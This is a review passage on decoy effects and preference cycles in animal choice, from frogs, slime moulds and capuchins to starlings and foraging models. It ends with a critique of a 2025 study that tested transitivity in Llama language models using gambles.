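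Lea and Ryan suggest that choosing carefully in a noisy chorus could take a female longer and expose her to predators, so evolution may favour quick rules. *Decoy calls unexpectedly change a frog's mate preference* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) objects that a confused or hurried frog should lose her preference for B, not acquire one for A. Natenzon's account at least explains the reversal.

### A slime mould

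Decoys can affect the choices of *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould that has no neurons and spreads over its food as a single giant cell. In 2011 the biologists Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered starved slime moulds a food they liked and one they liked less, then added a third they liked even less. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports that the slime moulds then chose the first food much more often than before.

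One proposed mechanism is positive feedback, in which a small early lead for one food grows as more of the slime mould moves to it. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* applies the idea to group decisions generally, and notes that *Temnothorax* ant colonies are immune to the effect in some situations. Psychologists have often explained the decoy effect in humans by sophisticated reasoning, such as wanting a choice that can be justified. Slime moulds show the effect without such reasoning, so finding it in a new kind of subject is little evidence of how that subject decides.

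### Capuchins with and without an effect

A 2017 experiment with seven capuchin monkeys found no reliable response to decoys, although simpler organisms do respond to them. The monkeys used a touchscreen to choose between a slice of green pepper and a slice of yellow, and the decoy was half a slice of one colour. They took the decoys only 17% of the time, so they could evidently tell that half a slice was worse. But adding half a green slice cut the whole green slice's share of choices from 34% to 19%, and adding half a yellow slice cut the whole yellow slice's share from 66% to 49%. The odds of choosing one whole slice over the other didn't change significantly. Two further experiments with sweetened drinks found no effect either.

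One possible reason is that the monkeys judged by colour. A monkey that sees a whole green slice and a half green slice may conclude that green is the poorer kind that day. In the drinks experiments, researchers marked some bottles with shapes to avoid this problem, but without success.

Marini, Colaiuda and colleagues (2024), in *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making*, got a very different result with 12 capuchins. Their main change was to tailor the options to each monkey. They found a favourite food and a less preferred one for each animal, then increased the amount of the less preferred food until the monkey chose it over two pieces of the favourite more than half the time. For most monkeys this took four pieces. A decoy was the same food as its target with one piece fewer. A phantom decoy, which the monkey could see but not obtain, had one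 piece more than the target and sat behind a transparent panel. A third kind had one piece fewer and also sat behind a panel.

Averaging the 12 monkeys' results gives the following shares for the two pieces of favourite food.

| Added option | Resembling the favourite | Resembling the other food |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 58% |
| One piece fewer, available | 69% | 26% |
| One piece fewer, out of reach | 77% | 25% |
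| One piece more, out of reach | 83% | 26% |

All six additions moved choices towards the food they resembled. Only the smallest shift, to 69%, wasn't significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With the phantom decoy for the favourite food, all 12 monkeys chose the favourite more often than at baseline. With the phantom decoy for the other food, 11 chose the favourite less often and one didn't change. Dilution can't explain the shifts caused by the unreachable options, because the monkeys couldn't choose those options. Any such shift also breaks regularity, because a fall in one food's share means an equal rise in the other's.

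The results depended on a control that is easy to leave out, the trials without a decoy that Marini and colleagues mixed into the main experiment. The monkeys chose their favourite food in 58% of these trials on average, compared with 29% when the researchers first set the amounts of food. If the researchers had compared the decoy trials with the earlier figure, the decoys for the less preferred food would have seemed to have almost no effect, and the shifts towards the favourite would have looked two to four times as large as they were.

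Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, because Marini and colleagues always put the decoy next to its target. A monkey that reached for the three pieces behind the panel and found them blocked would have had the target nearby, while the competitor was often further away. That could help explain why the phantom decoy had the largest effect on the favourite food. It wouldn't explain why a smaller, unreachable amount also had an effect, unless the monkeys were drawn to wherever most of one food lay. Varying the positions of decoy and target independently would show whether position contributed to the effect.

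Marini and colleagues list six earlier primate studies with mixed results. Three found no decoy effect: the capuchin experiment with peppers and drinks, one with 32 great apes, and one with rhesus macaques. The other three found an effect, two in capuchins and one in macaques that had to compare rectangles by size. Marini and colleagues argue that tailoring the options to each animal matters most, because among the experiments with food, only those that first measured each animal's preferences have found an effect. If a monkey strongly prefers one food, a decoy can do little to change its choice.

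### Two bats

The fringe-lipped bat hunts frogs by following their calls, so it listens for the same sounds as a female túngara frog. Researchers in Panama offered these bats two frog calls that differed in loudness and complexity, then added a decoy call that was worse in one or both respects. The bats' preference between the first two calls stayed the same.

The Jamaican fruit bat, a relative, did respond to a decoy. Hemingway, Aversa and colleagues (2021), in *Context-dependent preferences in wild fruit bats*, let 18 wild-caught bats choose between ripe banana and papaya, with and without unripe banana as a third option. Adding the unripe banana raised the preference for ripe banana over papaya by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 35 points). Eleven bats moved towards banana, four moved away and three didn't change. Only two bats shifted significantly when analysed individually,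 but most made fewer than 20 choices per test, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Hemingway and colleagues suggest that diet explains the difference between the species. This is possible, but the experiments also differed in many other ways. The hunters chose between sounds, while the fruit-eaters chose between foods they had just spent two nights sampling. The unripe banana was also not a strict decoy, and a few bats ate more of it than of the papaya. We can't tell from two species which of these differences mattered.

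### Food that wallabies could smell but not eat

Nearly all of these animals chose between a few simple options laid out for them. But two studies near Sydney tried phantom decoys on wild swamp wallabies, which find their food by smell among many other plants. Phantom decoys are practical here because an animal can't eat them, so they can't change how hungry it is or take choices from the other options.

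In *To eat, or not to eat*, Orlando, Banks and colleagues (2023) offered wallabies foods that differed in nitrogen, which the animals need, and cineole, a mildly toxic eucalyptus compound. Food A was low in both and food B was high in both. The phantom decoy was high in nitrogen and low in cineole. It lay under a perforated lid, with half a teaspoon of it on top as a sample. Cameras recorded 79 visits over two trials, one in summer and one in winter.

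Wallabies were more likely to investigate both available foods when the decoy was present (p = 0.025). Their choices didn't change significantly in either trial, whether Orlando and colleagues looked at the first food eaten, the first 20 seconds of eating or the first five minutes. The result closest to significance was a shift away from food A over five minutes in the winter trial (p = 0.07). The measure of investigation is loose, because a wallaby that ate some of each food counted as having compared them. The decoy may also have been weak, since wallabies in pilot tests preferred it to food A but not to food B.

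In *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, Jarvis, Banks and colleagues (2026) returned to the same park with a more attractive decoy and a longer learning period. The wallabies could eat all the foods for two days, and on the third day a mesh lid blocked access to the best one. Each of 45 feeding plots went through three conditions: two foods, two foods with the phantom decoy, and all three foods available.

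Across all visits, the phantom decoy made no significant difference to which food the wallabies ate first (p = 0.284). Jarvis and colleagues then compared the choices made at each plot with and without the decoy, reasoning that the same one or few animals probably kept returning to it. After the decoy was added, wallabies were more likely to switch foods at plots where the target had been eaten when there were two foods than at plots where the competitor had been eaten (p = 0.044). They conclude that the decoy pushed wallabies away from the target, the opposite of its effect on the capuchins.

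That conclusion doesn't follow from the test alone. Suppose wallabies eat the competitor first on 65% of visits, with or without a decoy, and each visit is independent of the last. Of 100 plots, 35 would start with the target, and 65% of those would switch to the competitor. The other 65 would start with the competitor, and 35% of those would switch to the target. About 23 plots would switch in each direction, leaving the overall split unchanged even though the switching rates differ greatly. A better test would compare the number of switches in each direction, or use switches between two nights without a decoy as a baseline.

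The study can't be used to tell whether decoys make wallabies investigate more, because the wallabies visibly sniffed the food in fewer than 10% of visits. In 88% of visits, they ate the first food they approached. The study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 2023 finding, which is evidence that a decoy can change how an animal inspects its options without a detectable change in what it eats.

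In paired tests before and after the main experiment, wallabies preferred the richest food to each of the other two. But when all three foods were available, they ate the richest one first on only eight of 32 visits, less often than either of the others. Their paired choices therefore poorly predicted their choices among three foods. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that three options overloaded the wallabies.

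### Why the results differ

Violations of the constant-ratio rule are widespread, occurring in insects, birds, mammals and a slime mould. Clear violations of regularity are rarer, and the best evidence for them comes from the experiments with jays, frogs and, in 2024, capuchins. The evidence doesn't support a general law that decoys help their targets.

The difference between perceptual and learned options doesn't explain why some experiments found a decoy effect and others didn't. The frogs and the fringe-lipped bats both judged sounds, but only the frogs changed their preferences when a decoy was added. The capuchins chose food in both experiments, with opposite results.

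The number of trials matters more. With 20 choices on each of two menus, the share of choices a single animal gives an option would have to shift by about 30 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, so a null result for one animal is weak evidence against an effect. Repetition may also strengthen the effect itself. In the macaque experiment with rectangles, all four monkeys that completed 3,000 trials showed some sign of the effect, compared with one of the three that completed 2,000. Several of the shifts in the 2024 capuchin experiment also grew from session to session, which suggests the monkeys were partly learning how to respond to the decoys.

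Pooling animals' choices can't create a violation of regularity, but it can hide one if some animals shift their choices towards the target and others away from it. Analysing each animal separately avoids this if each makes enough choices and the experimenter knows which animal is choosing, but the wallaby studies met neither condition.

The hardest problem is the direction of a decoy's effect. In an earlier capuchin experiment, Marini's team found that decoys close to the target attracted choices to it and that more distant ones shifted choices away. Jarvis and colleagues offer distance as one reason for the wallabies' apparent shift, since their decoy had 2.8 times as much nitrogen as the target. Such an explanation is easy to supply afterwards, whichever way choices shift. Marini and colleagues predicted in 2024 that all six of the options they added would draw choices to the target, and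 all six did. Jarvis and colleagues predicted a shift but not its direction, so a shift either way would have counted as a success.

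## Starlings and model foragers: why a well-adapted animal can look inconsistent

A third option can also change an animal's choices by changing how much the animal has eaten. Animals learn about options by trying them, so a third option that supplies more or less food than the other two leaves the animal better fed or hungrier by the time of the test. Schuck-Paim and colleagues designed their starling experiment to separate this effect from any effect of comparing the options, and in their design the two effects shifted choices in opposite directions.

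The birds chose mainly between a large option, which gave five units of food after 10 seconds, and a quick option, which gave two units after four seconds. (A unit was a fortieth of a gram of crushed pellets.) Both gave half a unit per second of waiting, and this ratio strongly predicts preference, so neither was an obvious favourite. The birds met two decoys, in separate treatments. The large decoy gave as much food as the large option but took 20 seconds. The small decoy was as fast as the quick option but gave only one unit. Each decoy was worse than its target in only one respect, so neither was a decoy in the strictest sense.

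After every meal, the keys stayed dark for a minute. The two decoys look equally poor if we count only the waiting time, but they provide food at very different rates once we include the pause.

| Option | Food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per minute, with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large option | 5 units | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick option | 2 units | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Large decoy | 5 units | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
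| Small decoy | 1 unit | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

If starlings showed the attraction effect, the large decoy would draw them towards the large option and the small decoy towards the quick one. But a bird trained with the large decoy also eats more in a session, and being fuller might change its choices in some other way.

### Separating the decoy from the food

Schuck-Paim and colleagues first changed the birds' intake without using decoys. Ten starlings chose between the large and quick options and received free food once in every block of trials, five units in one treatment and one unit in the other. These amounts matched what a bird would have eaten if it had taken the large or the small decoy on a quarter of its feeding opportunities. The birds preferred the large option overall, and more strongly when they had received less free food (p < 0.008), so hunger alone was enough to change how strongly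 they preferred it.

Twelve other starlings were then tested with the real decoys. For six of them, the decoys could affect how much they ate. For the other six, the computer delivered extra food twice in every block, which brought the total food and the total waiting time up to the same level whichever decoy was in use.

In the first group, the birds preferred the large option more strongly when they had trained with the small decoy than with the large one, although the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Hunger would produce this shift, which is the opposite of the attraction effect. The preference for the large option also grew faster during sessions with the small decoy (p = 0.006), as expected if the gap in food eaten was widening. In the group with equal intake, neither difference was significant (p = 0.68 and p = 0.32).

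The apparent violations depended on which trials the researchers compared. One comparison was between choices from the two main options in the treatment with the small decoy and choices from three options in the treatment with the large decoy. In the first group, the quick option had a larger share of choices among three options than among two, which looks like a violation of regularity (p = 0.049). The odds between the two main options also differed, which looks like a violation of the constant-ratio rule (p = 0.039). But each session mixed trials with two lit keys and trials with three, so the researchers could also compare the two kinds of trial within a single treatment, where the birds were equally hungry for both. Neither group showed a significant difference in that comparison (p > 0.1), and the group with equal intake showed none in any comparison.

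The decoy experiment is weak evidence on its own. Its significant effect came from only six birds, with a p-value of 0.049. If hunger explained that effect, a second violation of regularity should also have appeared, but the result was in the expected direction without being significant. Six birds are also too few to rule out a moderate effect in the other group, and a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't by themselves show that the groups differ. The extra food also left the second group better fed overall, which might have made those birds less sensitive to everything, including decoys.

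The case for hunger rests more on how the results fit together. The ten birds that never saw a decoy shifted in the same direction as the birds that did. When a single key flashed, starlings also took longer to start pecking in the treatment with more food, as expected if they were less hungry. This difference was significant in the experiment without decoys (p = 0.01) and in the group whose intake varied (p = 0.003), but not in the group with equal intake (p = 0.13).

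### Why a hungrier bird chooses more carefully

It isn't obvious why hunger should favour the large option, since a hungry bird might be expected to want food quickly. Schuck-Paim and colleagues start from the fact that animals seldom take the best option every time. A starling may need to sample poorer options now and then in case they have improved. If it samples them more often when it loses less by doing so, its preference for the large option should weaken as it fills up, because each extra unit of food is worth less to a bird that already has plenty.

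Suppose the value of a bird's reserves grows with their square root. A bird with ten units in reserve would have 15 after the large option and 12 after the quick one, and the square roots of these numbers differ by 0.41. With 40 units in reserve, the same choice leads to 45 or 42, whose square roots differ by only 0.23. The large option gives three more units in both cases, but the well-fed bird loses only about half as much value by mistakenly choosing the quick one.

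Something similar may happen in monkeys. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, a monkey named Ada chose between pairs of foods, including apple, sweet potato and white bread, when sated, partly sated and hungry. When sated, she produced several preference cycles. She faced each pair only twice, so a few careless choices between foods she liked about equally could have produced them. A sated animal's cycles may therefore reflect how little the choice matters to it more than how it values the options.

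Hunger doesn't always shift choices the way it did in the starlings. Schuck-Paim and colleagues cite other experiments in which deprived animals shifted toward smaller, quicker rewards. In their own setup, with a minute between meals, the quick option was a poor way to get food because it saved only six seconds of waiting and gave three fewer units of food. If animals risk starving or losing a delayed meal, the prediction could reverse. A researcher who mentions hunger only after seeing the results can therefore use it to explain a shift in either direction.

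### Jays and hummingbirds reconsidered

Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger, or something like it, could explain two other reports of irrational choices by animals. The first is a separate experiment by Thomas Waite, who also ran the gray jay experiment that found the cycles. He gave one group of jays 25 choices between a tube with one raisin and a tube with three, all placed half a metre inside. He gave another group 25 choices between two tubes with one raisin each. Both groups then chose between one raisin 30 centimetres inside a tube and three raisins 70 centimetres inside. The jays that had previously been offered only single raisins were more willing to go the extra distance for three.

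Waite took this as evidence that earlier options had biased the birds' judgement. But by then each bird in the first group had collected about 62 raisins, and each bird in the second about 25. The second group therefore had smaller winter stores and more to gain from a risky trip. Stored food could also have affected the experiment on cycles, because a jay's growing hoard may change what the next raisin is worth even if its stomach isn't full.

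The second case is the 2002 hummingbird experiment, in which a decoy moved the birds towards the competitor. The target supplied 81.9 joules per second of feeding, the competitor 92.0 and the decoy 59.5. A bird that divided its feeding time equally between the target and the competitor would take in about 87 joules per second. If it then gave a fifth of its time to the decoy and split the rest equally, its intake would fall by 6%, to about 81.5. A hungrier bird would have reason to shift towards the competitor, the richest flower, as these birds did.

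Neither reinterpretation has been tested in the way the starlings were. A hummingbird could make up a 6% shortfall by feeding more often, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues say researchers would need to check the intervals between feeding bouts. They don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency. It can't easily explain why the frogs and capuchins shifted their choices when they met decoys they couldn't reach.

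An animal's past can also affect its choices. *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* reports a test in which seven starlings chose between two keys that each delivered food after ten seconds. One key had ranked higher among the options presented with it in training, and the birds chose it 69.7% of the time, with every bird above half. The delay still mattered, because the birds chose the same key only 19.8% of the time against a five-second key that had ranked equally high. The two ten-second keys offered the same thing at the moment of choice, so the preference between them must have come from what the birds had learned earlier. Biologists use the term state-dependent valuation for effects of an animal's condition both when it chooses and when it learns. An experimenter who controls only the animal's condition when it chooses can still mistake a difference in training for an inconsistency.

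### Starlings that passed

In *Starlings uphold principles of economic rationality for delay and probability of reward* (2013), Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik tested starlings on many more options. They trained some birds with five options that differed in how long the food took to arrive, and others with six that differed in how likely it was to arrive. The birds then chose repeatedly from various pairs and triples. Their choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, which all of Waite's jays had violated, and adding a third option didn't change the preference between the other two.

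Random dilution could explain how a third option affected Bateson's starlings. It would also have changed the odds in the experiment by Monteiro and colleagues, but the odds didn't change, so their birds can't have been choosing that way.

But each of their experiments varied only one attribute, which makes consistency easier. Waite's jays had to weigh food against safety, whereas a bird comparing a five-second delay with a ten-second delay has nothing to trade off. A slow option also can't act as a decoy that favors one of two faster options over the other, because it's worse than both. The results show that starlings can order delays, and probabilities, on a stable scale, but not whether they combine two attributes as consistently. The 2004 experiment varied both delay and amount, but it used only one main pair of options and few birds.

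### Cycles that help an animal survive

So far, we have explained inconsistent choices by changes in the animal's hunger from one test to the next. Some biologists have gone further and argued that an animal may choose in a cycle even when its state is the same each time, and that this can be its best strategy. The evidence comes from mathematical models used to calculate which behaviour maximises fitness, an animal's expected success in surviving and reproducing.

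*What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) describes one such model, which Houston, McNamara and Steer published in 2007. An animal has to get through the winter without starving. It can forage in three ways, which offer the same amount of food but differ in their chance of success and risk from predators. The animal's best strategy includes a preference cycle when its energy reserves are within a range between full and nearly empty.

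The animal in the model can choose in a circle even if it has the same reserves when it meets each of the three pairs, unlike the diner, whose appetite changed during the meal. It faces the choice repeatedly, so it does best by planning for the whole series. Whether it should take a risk now depends on the options it will have if its reserves drop, and those differ from pair to pair. Giving animals equal amounts of food before each test would therefore not remove this kind of cycle. Veit's illustration is a conference guest who takes a steak, then a salad, then sliced peaches on successive trips to the buffet. The guest is closer to the diner, because he or she has eaten more each time.

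In 2014 McNamara, Trimmer and Houston found cycles in a model that doesn't involve hunger. The model has two premises, according to the University of Bristol's press release *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*. The options available now indicate which options will be available soon, and at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle than the others. An animal can't take another item while it is busy with one, so to get as much energy as possible over the long run, it has to consider what it will be able to eat once it has finished.

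### A worked example

Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, work through a version of the model with simplified timing. An animal can eat three kinds of food:

| Food | Energy | Handling time | Energy per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |

A and C always disappear after one unit of time, whether or not the animal takes them, so it has only one chance to eat either. B stays for good if it's there at the start. A food that is absent at the start never appears. The animal wants the most energy it can get over 20 units of time.

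If A and B are available, the animal should choose B, because it can eat B four times for 32 units of energy or A once for 20. If B and C are available, it should choose C, because it can eat C first for 18 and then B twice for 16, for a total of 34, which is more than the 32 it would get from eating B four times. If A and C are available, it should choose A for 20, because eating C would give it 18 and then nothing for the remaining ten units of time.

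| Foods available | Best plan | Energy | Best alternative | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B four times | 32 | A: 20 | B |
| B and C | C, then B twice | 34 | B four times: 32 | C |
| A and C | A | 20 | C, then nothing: 18 | A |
| A, B and C | C, then B twice | 34 | B four times: 32 | C |

The animal prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, which is a preference cycle. It also violates independence, because it chooses A when only A and C are available but switches to C when B is added. This violates regularity as well, because adding B raises C's share of choices from zero to 100%. The animal never eats B first when all three are available, but B still affects its choice by giving it another option after eating C.

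The same cycle occurs over any period longer than 20, because the animal goes on eating B, if it has B, and the same plans remain best by the same margins. But the cycle does depend on the handling times. If all three foods took equally long, the animal's later options would be the same whatever it ate first, so it should always take the food with the most energy.

A small change in what the animal can expect to find could reverse its choice of A over C. C supplies only two units of energy less than A and leaves ten units of time free, so the animal should take C if it can expect to find more than two units of energy in that time. Suppose that B sometimes appears just as the animal finishes C, and stays long enough for the animal to eat it twice, for 16 units. If the probability of this is p, C is worth 18 + 16p on average, which exceeds 20 when p is more than one eighth. The cycle therefore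 depends on the absence of B being a reliable sign that B isn't coming.

This also limits how far a trader could exploit such an animal with a money pump. The trader would have to keep bringing back B to complete the cycle. An animal that saw this would have reason to expect B again, and once it thought the chance was above one in eight, it should prefer C to A, which would end the cycle. An animal that couldn't learn this would remain exploitable, even though its choices had been the best possible in its old surroundings.

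### Can the model explain real cycles?

Researchers have yet to show that bees or jays choose in cycles for this reason. In Waite's experiment, each jay met the same pair of options on 50 visits in a row. When a pair keeps coming back, an animal should always take the option with the higher rate to get as much energy as possible, so its choices wouldn't form a cycle. In the example, it would prefer C to B, B to A, and C to A. So the model can explain cycles in such an experiment only if the animal keeps using rules that suited it in the wild.

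In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty, who tested the slime moulds, says that foraging animals rarely have all their options in front of them at once. They usually meet one item and must decide whether to take it or keep looking. A rule that works well for that decision may go wrong when an experimenter offers several items at once.

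Huneman and Martens call this kind of explanation a mismatch hypothesis because it appeals to a difference between the conditions in which a rule evolved and those in which the animal uses it. They distinguish it from a trade-off hypothesis, in which a quick rule that takes little effort succeeds because it works well in the situations an animal usually meets, despite occasional errors in rare ones. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because a situation new to a species is also one its ancestors rarely met.

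Both hypotheses can also explain too much. Huneman and Martens discuss the suggestion that hummingbirds violate independence because their ancestors only ever had to choose between two options. If that were the full explanation, other birds with a similar history should also have trouble with three. But the starlings that Monteiro and colleagues studied chose consistently among three options after long training, so anyone defending the suggestion would have to explain why hummingbirds are different.

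Latty proposed a better test, in which animals learn to forage for items that disappear and reappear with different probabilities. The 2014 model predicts that animals will choose A over C if they learn that a missing B won't come back, but C over A if they learn that it often does, even though A and C themselves haven't changed.

### Describing the options differently

Some economists and philosophers deny that the forager violates any rule of consistent choice. The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that the results were neither anomalous nor surprising, because the animal has more than three options once we count the chances that foods will appear or disappear. Huneman and Martens develop the same objection with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. You accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea when the alternative is staying at home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of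 tea or cocaine, you stay at home. You have learned something about the host from the offer of cocaine, so tea at this house is no longer the same option.

The objection separates what an animal can choose from what it has preferences about. The forager chooses among A, B and C, but it cares about what it will have eaten after 20 units of time. There are four outcomes to consider:

- C, then B twice: 34 units of energy
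- B four times: 32
- A: 20
- C, then nothing: 18

The animal always picks the option that leads to the highest energy total it can reach. Its preferences over these totals are transitive, and the totals serve as a utility function. Choosing C leads to the best outcome when B is available and to the worst when it isn't, so switching between A and C is consistent with those preferences.

The reply works for this example, but a careless version of it could make any set of choices consistent. Suppose we treat A offered with B as a different option from A offered with C. Three pairs then contain six options instead of three, and no test compares an option from one pair with an option from another. Whatever the animal chooses, we can give the chosen member of each pair a value of 1 and the other a 0. The axioms would then rule out no single run of three choices, whether made by a jay, a slime mould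 or a coin toss.

A redescription explains choices only if it names something that we can measure or change without looking at those choices, such as a starling's food intake or the earlier text in a language model's prompt. The starling experiment is a good example because several results would have counted against the hunger explanation. The birds might not have changed their preference when they received free food without a decoy. The shift might have persisted when all the birds ate the same amount, or it might have appeared between the two-key and three-key trials of a single session. By contrast, no result could count against a description that gives every option a new name in every menu.

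The redescription of the forager's choices could pass the same kind of test. In this account, the animal switches from A to C because it expects to eat B afterwards. An experimenter could offer the same three foods but change that expectation by making B more or less likely to stay. If the animal still switched when B always vanished before the animal had finished C, the explanation would be wrong.

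An odd choice may come from ignorance, so it also helps to test what an animal has learned. *Irrational choice and the value of information* reports that starlings preferred an option that told them in advance whether food was coming, even though they got less food by choosing it. Its explanation is that such information is useful in the wild, where an animal can act on it. But the birds might instead have misjudged the probabilities. To check, the researchers let six birds choose directly between the signals that normally appeared after a choice. Two of these signals each meant a 50% chance of food. The birds chose the signal for certain food over these two 89% and 83% of the time, and the signal for no food over them only 4% and 6% of the time. They had evidently learned which signals were better, which rules out ignorance but doesn't establish that the paper's explanation is right.

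Huneman and Martens themselves warn against explaining away every odd choice as a side effect of a good rule. They draw on the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who complained in 1979 that their colleagues were too ready to invent an advantage for every trait. Without a quantitative model and evidence for it, one can always make up past environments in which the animal's behaviour would have helped it.

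### Three senses of "rational"

Part of the disagreement is over the word "rational". Alex Kacelnik, a co-author of both the 2004 and the 2013 starling studies, distinguishes three senses. Philosophers and psychologists mostly call a creature rational if it reasons well and forms its beliefs for good reasons. Economists call it rational if its choices are consistent, meaning that they could come from maximising some utility function. Biologists call behaviour rational if it maximises fitness. A creature can be rational in one sense but not another, and each sense needs different evidence.

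Consistent choices don't show that an animal is well adapted, just as they don't show good reasoning. An animal that always chose the least nourishing food on offer would have perfectly transitive preferences but would soon starve. In *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) take up this point from Kacelnik and his colleagues and say that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. They discuss, for example, an animal that sometimes takes a poorer food to check whether conditions have changed. Its choices may look inconsistent, but the habit can benefit the animal when the poorer source improves.

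Claims that a behaviour maximises fitness need particular care, because researchers seldom measure fitness directly and usually measure something expected to go with it, such as energy intake. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, a recent study of a bias in the monkeys' choices, argues that natural selection doesn't work by coherence and that choices which look irrational may be adaptive. But it leaves the question of how far such biases affect the monkeys' fitness to future studies, so its suggestion is still a hypothesis about the capuchins. Similarly, the models of 2007 and 2014 prove that a cycle can maximise fitness under stated conditions, but not that any animal lives under those conditions.

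Of the three senses, Huneman and Martens are hopeful about joining two, the economists' and the biologists'. Fitness can serve as utility, and if we define preferences over outcomes, as with the forager's four totals, the best strategy is consistent. They think this removes many supposed conflicts between the two senses, and that the real conflicts are by-products of rules that work well on the whole.

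Veit thinks the search for a single concept is a mistake. Transitivity, for Veit, is a simplifying assumption, and whether scientists should include it in a model depends on what the model is for. An economist who wants to assign utilities to a few options may need it, while a biologist who wants to know how a bee compares flowers may learn more without it. Veit therefore thinks that whether Waite's jays were irrational is a badly posed question. Veit also rejects the idea that reanalyses like that of Regenwetter and colleagues make other models unnecessary, even if most of the data turn out to fit transitive preferences.

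One argument against Veit is that transitivity is part of the idea of preference. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared preference to length. If length weren't transitive, it would be unclear what we meant by measuring it with numbers, and Davidson thought the same was true of preference. Veit answers with an example from Anand, a critic of the transitivity axiom. The best team in a league may regularly lose to a lower team whose players happen to suit the match, and nobody finds this paradoxical. Whether an animal's options are more like lengths or teams depends on how it compares them. The starlings' delays seem to behave like lengths, while the jays' tubes may behave more like teams because the attribute that decides the choice can vary with the pair.

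Veit's pluralism about the word "rational" is persuasive, but experiments can settle some disputes without anyone agreeing on a definition. Schuck-Paim and colleagues and the researchers they criticise disagree about what caused a shift in choices, which an experiment can test. If a starling's preference still shifted with the decoy after researchers had equalised its intake, hunger couldn't be the explanation, whichever of the three senses of "rational" we used.

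## Gambles and moral dilemmas: language models under the statistical tests used for animals

The psychologist Clintin Davis-Stober, a co-author of the 2021 guide to testing transitivity in animals, is also the senior author of two studies that apply such tests to language models. The earlier study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), tested ten of Meta's Llama models with the kind of gambles that psychologists use to look for preference cycles in people. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and the other five were versions trained further to chat or follow instructions.

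Each gamble offered a chance of winning a sum of money, such as $5.00 with probability 7/24. There were five sets of five gambles, and within a set the gambles with larger prizes were meant to have lower chances of winning. Song and colleagues presented every pair to the models in both orders and in six wordings. The wordings gave the chance as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize with a dollar sign, with the word "dollars" or as a bare number. They ran each prompt with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random draws, for a total of 60,000 choices. Every trial started afresh, so the models had no equivalent of a jay's growing hoard.

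### Measuring the evidence with Bayes factors

For each language model, wording and set of gambles, Song and colleagues tested both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model, for a total of 600 tests. They measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which here is the probability of the data under the transitivity model being tested divided by their probability under a model that allows any choice probabilities, including cyclic ones. A Bayes factor above 3.16 (the square root of 10) counted as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 counted as a violation, and anything in between was inconclusive.

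The Bayes factor is simple to calculate if every combination of choice probabilities is equally likely at the outset. With five gambles, about 12% of the combinations satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. If the observed choices raise the chance that the true combination is one of these to 60%, the Bayes factor is 60 divided by 12, or 5, which supports transitivity. If they lower the chance to 3%, the Bayes factor is 0.25, which counts as a violation. The chance can't exceed 100%, so the Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity can't exceed about 8. The limit for the mixture model is 20, because only 5% of combinations satisfy it. With three gambles, 75% of combinations satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so its Bayes factor can't exceed 1.33, and no amount of data would count as substantial support.

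Only 11 of the 600 tests showed a violation, ten of the mixture model and one of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruction-following models, seven of them from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model. Six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave the chance as a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign. Song and colleagues suspect the extra training made the models' answers more variable, but they didn't test this.

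A model can do well on these tests without having any preference among the gambles. Because Song and colleagues pooled the two presentation orders, a model that always answered "Gamble 1" would choose each gamble in a pair 50% of the time, like a jay that always entered the left tube. Those proportions are well within what the mixture model allows, and the Bayes factor would be close to its maximum of 20. The weak test would be inconclusive, because the choices wouldn't favour any ranking. The base models consistently fitted the mixture model best, as we'd expect if they were mostly guessing or following position, but we can't tell from the pooled choices whether they were.

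The sample was also small. Each pair of gambles had 20 choices per wording, as in Tversky's experiment on people. The printed list of ten seeds includes one number twice, and because the program reset the seed before every trial, the repeated seed would have produced the same answers again. If the list is accurate, each pair had 18 separate draws per wording.

### A set of gambles that doesn't match its source

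Three of the five sets come from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, but the second doesn't match the original.

| Gamble | Tversky's original | As printed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8/24 chance of $5.00 | the same |
| B | 10/24 chance of $4.75 | the same |
| C | 12/24 chance of $4.50 | the same |
| D | 14/24 chance of $4.25 | 10/24 chance of $4.24 |
| E | 16/24 chance of $4.00 | 11/24 chance of $4.00 |

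In the original, each smaller prize comes with a better chance of winning. In the printed version, D has the same chance as B but a smaller prize, and both D and E are worse than C in both respects. The chances printed for D and E match those of the last two gambles in Tversky's first set, so this looks like a copying error. It matters only if the models saw these gambles, because then one set in five lacked the chain of small trade-offs that is supposed to produce cycles. Three of the 11 violations came from this set, and leaving it out would give eight in 480 tests, nearly the same rate.

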